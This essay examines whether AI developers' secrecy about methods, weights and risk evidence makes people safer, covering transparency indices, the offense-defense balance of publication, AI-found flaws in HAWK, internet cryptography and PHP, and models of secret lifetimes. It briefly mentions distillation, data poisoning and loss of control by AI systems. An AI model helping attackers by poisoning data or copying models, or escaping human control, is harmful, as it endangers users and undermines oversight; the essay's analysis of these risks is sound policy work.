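# Public understanding of AI science and whether secrecy about AI methods makes anyone safer

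## What AI developers keep secret, and from whom

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they publish only part of what they know about them. OpenAI and Google, for example, sell access to their leading models without revealing the models' size or how much data they were trained on. Developers defend this secrecy partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, arguing that a detailed account of how to build a powerful AI system would also help criminals and hostile states. Critics answer that secrecy prevents anyone outside the companies from checking whether the systems are safe.

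Defenders of secrecy hold that withholding AI methods protects people, while defenders of openness hold that publishing them lets the public judge AI's risks and benefits. Both claims are empirical, and they could both be false. Secrets might leak too quickly to protect anyone, and the public might learn nothing useful from a technical paper.

Developers may keep a system's method, its weights or evidence of its risks secret. The method is how the developer made the system, including the design, the training data, the training procedure, the computing power and the ideas behind them. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Risk evidence is the test results, incident records and internal measurements that help show how dangerous the system is. A company can have good reasons to protect its weights even if its reasons for hiding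 incident records are poor.

### How a developer builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. At each stage of development, the developer learns things it can keep secret.

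Engineers first design the model, a neural network made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength. Most leading models share one published design, the transformer, so the main design details left for developers to keep secret are the network's size and how it differs from the standard transformer.

Developers gather training data from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material, sometimes including passages that contain dangerous knowledge. They can keep secret their sources, the proportions in which they mix them, their filtering methods, the terms of their licences with publishers and what they pay the people who label examples.

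In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths so that it does better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can conceal how much computing power it used, what hardware it used, and how it set up the training procedure.

A model's weights are the connection strengths that training produces. They hold the product of all the spending on training in a form that anyone with access can copy. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without understanding how it was made, but a rival who learns the method still has to find the chips, data and money to use it. People who argue about "releasing AI" often don't distinguish releasing weights from publishing methods, though the consequences are quite different.

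Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, but the result is a poor product. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and rewards good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or computer code that passes an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to using more computing time on each question, whereas earlier progress came largely from making models bigger. This shift has presumably made post-training methods more valuable secrets.

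Throughout, the developer tests the model for usefulness and for dangers, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer can withhold the results, publish them without saying how it obtained them, or publish a report on the dangers with passages removed. It then builds the model into a product with filters and monitoring, and either releases it to customers or uses it only in-house. Once the model is in use, incident records begin to accumulate, covering break-ins, misuse, and failures that no test predicted.

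Developers may also keep secret the security flaws that their models find in other people's software. Models that read code well can find many of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The case for keeping such a flaw secret is strong at first, because attackers who learned of it could target anyone running the software, but it weakens once users have installed the fix.

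### Keeping a secret from some people and not others

A developer can give some audiences access to its work and shut out others. These audiences include the general public, rival companies, criminals, foreign states, regulators, and outside evaluators (specialists who test models but are not on the developer's staff). For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

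Regulators can also learn things that the public cannot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that companies use only internally, increasingly to automate AI research. It distinguishes public documents about these models, such as the "system cards" that accompany a release, from private periodic reports to authorities under new rules in California, New York and the European Union. Information too sensitive for a system card may still be appropriate to include in a private report.

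The separation can also work against the public. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a competitor or a foreign laboratory copy some of the stronger model's abilities just by having access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, and the technique works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. The rival does not learn the original method and cannot overtake the best models through distillation alone. But a well-equipped rival may still get much of what it wanted, while the public learns nothing more about how the model was made.

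Models with open weights reverse this pattern, because anyone can download them but the developer often keeps the method secret. Criminals can run these models, remove their safeguards and work unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full data recipe. Calling a model "open" or "closed" therefore explains very little about what is kept secret, and anyone who claims that a secret protects people has to specify who it is kept from.

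### What "safer" can mean

Anyone who claims that secrecy about AI methods makes people safer also has to specify the danger. Most people take "safer" to mean less misuse, with fewer attackers managing to use AI for hacking, fraud or weapons. Secrecy reduces misuse if the withheld knowledge would have helped attackers more than defenders, which varies from one piece of knowledge to the next.

Secrecy might also make AI safer by slowing its development. If each company has to rediscover what its rivals already know, there may be more time for precautions. But secrecy could instead speed up development, since a company that cannot see how far ahead its rivals are may overestimate their lead and hurry.

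Another risk is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Secrecy can help or hinder efforts to prevent this. Keeping the questions in a safety test secret protects the test, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. But if a developer also hides the results, outside researchers cannot spot warning signs that its own staff missed or chose to ignore.

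Finally, people may want protection from the developer. If only one company knows how to build the most powerful systems, it has power over everyone else, and keeping its methods secret almost necessarily adds to that power.

Suppose a company discovers a much cheaper way to train models and keeps it secret. Criminals and rivals cannot use it, which probably reduces misuse and may slow the AI race. But independent researchers cannot study whether the technique makes models harder to control, and the company's lead over the rest of society grows. People who agree on all these effects could still disagree about whether the secrecy made the world safer, because they worry about different risks.

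*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, lists other reasons developers have for silence: competitive advantage, intellectual property, and legal or reputational risks such as copyright claims. A safety argument can still be right when the company making it has a commercial motive. But if the company would have kept quiet anyway, its claim that publication would be dangerous is only weak evidence of danger.

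Safety has been given as a reason both for OpenAI's early openness and for its later secrecy. When it began as a non-profit laboratory, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Elektor's *OpenAI* (2015) presented this openness as an answer to the threat of human-level AI ending up in the hands of a few. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research, but that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety research would become more important. In 2023 it released GPT-4 with a long technical report on what the model could do and where it failed. OpenAI left out the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method,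 citing both competition and safety (*From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, 2026). For later models it has spread its documentation across system cards, launch posts and web pages.

### How much developers disclose now

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Thirty cover the model itself, including its tested abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

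Seven companies each filled in a report about their flagship model, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. Companies earned points for disclosing information, so alarming test results would earn the same score as reassuring ones.

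The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. (Wan and colleagues give the new figure as 40 in their abstract, while Stanford CRFM's web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41.) IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history. Elon Musk's company xAI and the image-generation firm Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Among the best-known frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. IBM's result makes it hard to argue that commercial pressures rule out disclosure. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask what they are buying, and its flagship model was comparatively small and cost about $10 million.

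Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effect on society. On average, companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their data and 26% for computing power. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model worked out the answers or memorized them. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability tests more often than risk tests because good capability scores help sell a product, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

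The fall from 58 to 40 mostly reflects changes in the test and in which companies were scored. The researchers rewrote the test: 55 indicators are new, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only 9 are unchanged. They deliberately made several criteria stricter. They also scored four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. Based on the published figures, the nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of only five or six points, and even that reflects both real changes in behaviour and harder questions. By Stanford CRFM's count, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as high as company-written ones.

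Still, some of the decline is real. On indicators that changed little or not at all, Wan and colleagues found companies withholding information they had once disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the company released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

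Asking the same questions about every release gives better evidence on the trend. Islam and Zaman (2026, *What Carries Forward?*) applied the same 24 pre-training indicators from the Index to 41 releases from 17 families of downloadable models. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, disclosure fell eleven times, rose six times and stayed level seven times, a drift towards secrecy with many exceptions. Models that came with weights but little else met about 5 of the 24 criteria on average, and none met more than 10. A chatbot did the first round of coding and both researchers then checked all of it, so the exact totals are less reliable than the pattern. *MÖVE* (2026), an assessment of models for the German public sector, found gaps in the same areas, with only 7 of 39 models fully documenting how their developers curated the data.

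No 2026 edition of the Index had appeared by early December 2026, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* still used the 2025 figures in November. The paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the journal version of the 2025 edition. Its scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, which the companies have since replaced.

The Index also recorded companies' reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used one standard sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, calling the information "proprietary" and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property, but not safety. Google gave more specific answers. It said that details of training data could help someone poison the data by planting corrupted examples where a future model will pick them up. It also said that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal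 its approach to competitors and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its systems. It cited business confidentiality for not disclosing the total cost of its models, and said that some effects on society were difficult to measure.

So even as Google presents it, the safety argument covers data, design and computing power, but not costs or social effects. Security also doesn't always require secrecy, even about protective measures. Eight of the thirteen companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed what they do to prevent theft of their weights, and Wan and colleagues judge that the level of disclosure they asked for reduces security little, if at all.

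## Estimating what publication would give attackers

Google's safety reasons for withholding details of its training data and computing power depend on an estimate that publication would help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) broke this kind of estimate into parts that outsiders can examine one at a time in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They took the term "offence-defence balance" from the study of war, where it describes how easy attacking is compared with defending, and applied it to pieces of knowledge.

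Shevlane and Dafoe's paper came out of a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase borrowed from computer security. Critics also used arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against their misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that rules for software flaws would suit AI research, and they built their framework to show how the two fields differ.

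The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out military instability and unemployment, as well as the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight. A finding that publication would help attackers therefore doesn't settle whether to publish.

### What attackers would gain

Even if nobody publishes the knowledge, attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less keeping it secret helps.

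Attackers might also read the same thing in someone else's paper, and researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the estimate, because if every group reasons this way, they will all publish even what they would all prefer to keep secret. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right for setting a field's norms, but it is less useful to a single company whose rival is about to publish, since staying silent would keep the information from attackers for only a few more weeks.

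To benefit from published research, attackers also have to find it, understand it and have whatever else it requires. A description of a training procedure is little use to a fraudster without thousands of chips, whereas ready-made attack code may take almost no skill to use. Even defensive knowledge can help attackers, since the design of a system for detecting fakes shows a forger what to avoid.

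The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs between parts of the same publication. A scientific insight mostly helps strong research groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it after reading the paper. Model weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

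### What defenders would gain

Defenders, too, might already know what a paper reveals. Publication can give them a technical insight or alert them to a problem. An alert helps little if the danger was obvious, but more if the system has many weaknesses that defenders haven't found.

If publication does tell defenders something new, its value depends on how many more people will work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and whether it can be widely adopted. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of the system's basic design. Defenders can detect and stop some attacks, while others would overwhelm any defence. A company can fix its own website centrally, but replacing the locks in a city's buildings requires thousands of owners to act.

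### Why the lesson of software flaws may not carry over

People who find a flaw in software usually first tell those who can fix it, then tell the public after a set time. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this practice, called coordinated disclosure, often favours defence. Programmers can often write a fix, or patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less.

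Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and hotels use. The only complete fix was to replace the systems, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publication favors attackers even more in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

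Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research has more in common with these fields, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Warning everyone to be suspicious may also make people stop believing true information.

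Automatic detection helps only up to a point. Researchers built Grover, a model that generates fake news for research purposes, and filtered out the articles that its detector caught. The rest were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Detecting fake voices might require surveillance of people's calls. Defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who might well have made the discovery without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

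They measured none of this, and their examples come from a time when much of the worry was about fake text and speech. Models now find flaws in software, and programmers can patch these like any others, so the lessons of computer security apply to them after all. But those lessons don't apply to the method for building the model, because no patch can remove it, and anyone who learns it and has the chips can build a model to look for more flaws.

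### Dangerous ideas and dangerous data

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), distinguished hazards that lie in data from hazards that lie in ideas. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is dangerous data, and so is the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea can be dangerous without any such details, as was the idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb. (Bostrom also described attention hazards, where talking about a danger draws people towards causing it.)

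A model's weights and full training recipe are data, while the discovery that a certain kind of training works is an idea. Ideas are much harder to keep secret than data. An employee can tell a rival one in a sentence, and a company may reveal one just by announcing a result, since competitors then know that the result is possible.

How much an idea helps attackers depends on whether they can fill in the details. A strong laboratory may need only the idea, but a criminal gang probably needs the data. So a developer that announces a result but withholds the details may protect people from the gang but not from the laboratory.

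### Whether only the added risk counts

Advocates of openness often argue that a new publication should be judged only by the harm it makes possible beyond what criminals can already do with textbooks, search engines and downloadable models. Without such a baseline, a company could justify keeping almost anything secret, because almost any knowledge can help someone do harm.

This test is hard to fault for a single publication on a single date, but each paper raises the baseline against which the next is judged. A long series of papers could pass one by one, each adding only a little to what attackers have, and together give them something dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing a line of research and the models likely to come out of it, not just the weaknesses of the latest model.

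The added risk also tends to grow as AI becomes more capable. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Later models, including Grover, let users specify details such as the headline. The change has been faster in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), language models went in one year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. An assessment at the start of that year could have correctly found no added risk, but it would have been out of date by the end.

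### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a widely used system has a flaw, and its operators will replace the system in 12 months whatever happens. If the discoverers withhold the flaw, 2 groups of attackers know about it anyway and can exploit it for all 12 months. If they publish it, 20 groups can exploit it until someone fixes it. Multiplying groups by months gives a rough measure of exposure.

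| Decision | Groups able to attack | Months | Group-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Publish, fix takes one month | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Publish, fix takes three months | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Publish, no fix | 20 | 12 | 240 |

Publishing the flaw is better than withholding it only if the fix takes less than 1.2 months (24 group-months divided by 20 groups). This threshold depends heavily on how many groups already know about the flaw, which is also the hardest number to find out. If 10 groups knew, withholding the flaw would give attackers 120 group-months, and publication would be better if the fix took less than 6 months.

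Coordinated disclosure can do better than either choice. If the discoverers tell only the people who can fix the flaw, and the fix takes three months, two groups can attack for three months, which is six group-months if everyone installs the fix at once. The measure is crude because it counts all groups as equally harmful, when one hostile state might do more damage than 18 petty criminals.

### HAWK, which nobody used yet

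In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Browsers use such schemes, for example, to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a US government search for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest keys, the expected work of breaking them fell by a factor of about 67 million, though larger keys remained impractical to break.

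Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its paper to US government and industry partners. On 28 July it released the paper with full technical details and demonstration code. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

This is an easy case for publication. No one relied on HAWK, so publication gave attackers no targets, and the only defence needed was for one team to withdraw its proposal. Publishing the code was also useful. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that anyone can verify a complete attack of this kind by running the code.

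The general lessons that Anthropic published along with the attack are harder to judge. Attackers learned that a current model can find mathematical flaws that experts have missed, and roughly what the search costs. Anthropic also released some of its prompts and the model's reasoning from similar work on a weakened version of another cipher. Attackers could try to apply these lessons to cryptography that people do rely on. Anthropic urged researchers to consider what to do if a model found flaws that immediately affected real systems.

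### Cryptography that people rely on

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the US government adopted to resist quantum computers.

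These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so programmers can't fix them by correcting a line of code. The defence is to switch to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, but switching is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years, and even after speeding up they are aiming for the first half of 2027. Because the fix is so slow, publishing the methods would probably help attackers far more than defenders. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the fix also won't protect messages that attackers have already intercepted and stored.

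Defenders also need very little of what the companies are withholding. A bank can adopt new cryptography without knowing how anyone would break the old kind, so the case for keeping the methods secret is strong. The case for not naming the algorithms is weaker, because a bank that knew which of its systems were exposed could replace those first, although attackers would also learn where to look.

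The silence also did harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure process messy and confusing. Without details, people speculated that widely used encryption had been broken and that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing separate research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. The companies say that work is unrelated.

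The joint statement kept the data secret, but any capable laboratory now knows from it that AI models can find weaknesses in cryptography that is in use today, and that a search may be worth paying for. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Withholding the methods therefore probably only allows time to replace the old algorithms before someone else makes the same discovery.

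### PHP, where word leaked before the fixes

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could, under the right conditions, let someone without a login run code on a server.

An outside audit had flagged one of the flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes how work on a fix repeatedly stalled, partly because the possible fixes risked breaking other software and partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that by 2026 the security firm Calif had developed working attacks that could do this, with some help from AI.

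Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and coordinated disclosure took ten weeks. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, notes that the fix for one flaw touched 390 files. PHP's developers publish source code, which operating-system makers and other distributors then have to package for users. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, adds that the developers also worked with firewall companies to give sites that updated late some protection. By the end, close to 100 vendors knew about the flaws.

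On 16 October one of the original researchers told another security firm, Chainguard, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the firm found the same flaw that night, using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). If so, a vague hint was enough for Chainguard to find the flaw without any details of it. Chainguard is a specialist firm, though, and a criminal with the same hint might have failed.

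Screenshots spread on social media on 20 October, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Chainguard then published its fixed versions more than six hours before the agreed time, which gave attackers a fix to study while other users were still waiting for theirs. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, told Barnes that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster.

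People involved disagree about how far attackers had got before the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, also dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity started shortly after the release. Lorenc says several security vendors had confirmed attacks before the release, but a PHP Foundation board member told Lorenc that people had only been probing. Both sides could be describing the same failed attempts. At the end of October, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

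The leak also misled defenders. Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, found that the rumours were right about how serious the danger was, but that the most repeated advice addressed only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that the official advisory put first for the other flaw. Site owners who relied on the rumours could have wrongly thought they were safe.

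Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may not receive a patch. In the invented example, suppose the discoverers keep the flaw quiet for 3 months while others prepare a fix, then publish it, and half of the systems never install the fix. The first 3 months add 6 group-months, as before. For the other 9 months, 20 groups can attack half of the systems, which counts as 90 more. The total of 96 is four times the exposure from withholding the flaw.

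If 10 groups already know about the flaw, coordinated disclosure and silence are equal, at 120 group-months each. If more than 10 know, coordinated disclosure is better. If Chainguard really could find the PHP flaw overnight, quite a few groups could probably have found it, which supports the decision to fix and publish.

### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

"Bad actors" could mean a hostile state or a bored teenager, so nobody can check an estimate unless it specifies which attackers are in the Goldilocks zone, able to use the discovery but not to make it themselves. It is also a mistake to consider only the most capable attacker, argue that it would have made the discovery anyway, and ignore the many weaker ones that would not. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this in discussing the debate over text generation, where people pointed to governments with their own researchers.

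An estimate should also count AI's help to both attackers and defenders. If AI can help a criminal turn a patch into an attack, it can presumably help a programmer write the patch. Counting only one of these effects will overstate or understate the danger of publishing. The estimate should also include attacks that happen after a fix comes out, because attackers can still exploit every system whose owner has not installed it.

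Estimates also go out of date. In 2024, the PHP developers believed that nobody could use the flaw to take over a server. That may have been reasonable then, but it needed another look as AI models improved. An estimate that has no date, or doesn't mention what current models can do, is probably out of date.

Some errors in these estimates show up only later. If outsiders reproduce a secret finding from a hint, its owner overestimated how much publication would have given them. If attackers are already trying to exploit a flaw before anyone has announced it, secrecy was protecting people less than its defenders thought. A long period without reported attacks after publication is weak evidence that the danger was smaller than predicted, because successful attackers have good reason to hide.

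## Estimating how long a secret will last

Keeping a discovery from attackers protects people only until the attackers get it some other way, and only if defenders use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are withholding attacks on internet cryptography while they and others move to newer standards. If a hostile state finds the same attacks next month, withholding them will have given defenders one extra month to make that move.

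### How secrets end

Some secrets end when another group discovers the same thing independently. This is likely when rival teams have read the same papers and want the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses, which suggests that a third laboratory could too.

People also leak secrets, on purpose or by accident. The security firm Calif, for example, published a video of its PHP attack too early. An engineer who changes jobs will remember which ideas worked and which failed, even without taking any files. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted staff and interns moving between AI laboratories among the important ways that ideas spread.

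Thieves can steal a model's weights or documents about its method. Any paying customer can attempt distillation without breaking in. When researchers suddenly stop publishing, outsiders may guess that the researchers have found something important.

Rivals learn different things by these routes. From silence they can learn at most that a secret exists, and through distillation they can copy abilities but not learn the methods behind them. A secret may therefore stop protecting against a rival that wanted the abilities while still protecting against one that wanted to know how to produce them.

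### A simple model

Suppose other groups would independently make a discovery at a rate of 1 a year, and leaks of all kinds would reveal it at a rate of 0.5 a year. A rate of 1 a year means a chance of about 1 in 52 in any given week. If the two causes act separately, their rates add up to 1.5 a year.

The secret's mean life is 1 divided by the total rate, or two-thirds of a year (8 months). Its chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−1.5*t*), where e is about 2.718, so it has a 22% chance of lasting one year. Half of such secrets would end within about five and a half months, which is shorter than the mean because a few long-lived secrets raise the mean.

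| Independent discoveries a year | Leaks a year | Mean life | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 months | 22% |
| 1 | 0 | 12 months | 37% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 months | 5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.4 months | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 months | 55% |

Stopping every leak would extend the first secret's mean life only from 8 months to 12, because other groups would still make the discovery. For the secret in the last row, which hardly anyone else is close to discovering, it would extend the mean life from 20 months to 10 years. So a company gains most from tight security when its discovery is far ahead of the field.

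### Where constant rates mislead

The model assumes that a secret is as likely to end in its first month as in any later month. With a total rate of 1.5 a year, the chance that it ends in the first month is 12%. This assumption may be reasonable for leaks, but a rival that has to design, train and test a new model can hardly finish in a month, even with good ideas.

Independent discovery also tends to become more likely as the rest of the field advances. Suppose its rate starts at 0.25 a year and rises steadily to 1.75 by the end of the first year, while the leak rate stays at 0.5. The secret's chance of lasting that year is still 22%, because the average rate is the same as in the constant model. But if the discovery rate keeps rising at the same pace, a secret that survives the first year has only a 5% chance of surviving the second, compared with 22% in the constant model.

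Uncertainty about the rate, by contrast, increases a secret's expected life. If the total rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 a year, it still averages 1.5, but the mean life is over 14 months and the chance of lasting a year is 34%. A secret that does last a year probably (88%) has the lower rate, so its owner can expect it to last a good while longer. The owner can only draw this conclusion if they know the secret has lasted, and thieves don't usually reveal what they have taken.

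The causes also affect each other, and adding their rates doesn't account for this. Chainguard says it found the PHP flaw within hours of hearing that something was coming, so a small leak set off an independent discovery.

An estimate of how long a new discovery will stay secret has to start from how many groups are working on the problem, how close they seem to be, and how long similar secrets lasted. Past cases are a biased guide because outsiders can't count the secrets that are still being kept.

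### The secrets of the atomic bomb

Physicists learned in the winter of 1938–39 that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If the split released more neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, tried to keep such results from Nazi Germany. In March 1939 Szilard and several friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships share their papers privately and delay printing them. British and American physicists agreed to cooperate, some reluctantly.

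Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because they doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact. An American news service had also wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already seen the neutrons that mattered. The team believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same question, though Weart found only one other group, at Columbia University in New York, doing a similar experiment. They published their estimate of the number of neutrons in April, and it prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. The French team had expected others to publish sooner than they would have, an easy mistake for researchers who cannot see their competitors' work.

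A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, worked better. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. This mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the most practical candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones, all without government involvement.

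German physicists made their own measurement in January 1941, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart suggests that if Fermi and Anderson had published their measurement, the course of the Second World War "might conceivably have been changed".

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives reason to doubt this. It recalculates the wartime results with modern data, in millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron. The figure is 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite of 1942, and 7.7 for the graphite that the Germans tested. The German sample really was poor, mainly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania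 for making graphite. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and needed what coke it had for steel.

The German army knew about the boron by February 1942 but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The Germans wouldn't have learned much from Fermi's figure either. Fermi and Anderson got 3.0 millibarns, probably through errors that cancelled out, and Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same value in Germany in 1939. Publication might have encouraged the Germans to look harder for clean graphite, but they still would have lacked the coke to make it. The secret lasted as long as it mattered, and it probably made less difference than Weart thought.

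The physicists may have done more good by withholding a paper that Louis Turner of Princeton wrote in May 1940. Turner predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also sustain a chain reaction. The element was plutonium, the explosive in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. But on 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process, because they hadn't seen how it related to fission. Researchers can't withhold a result for safety if they don't know it is dangerous.

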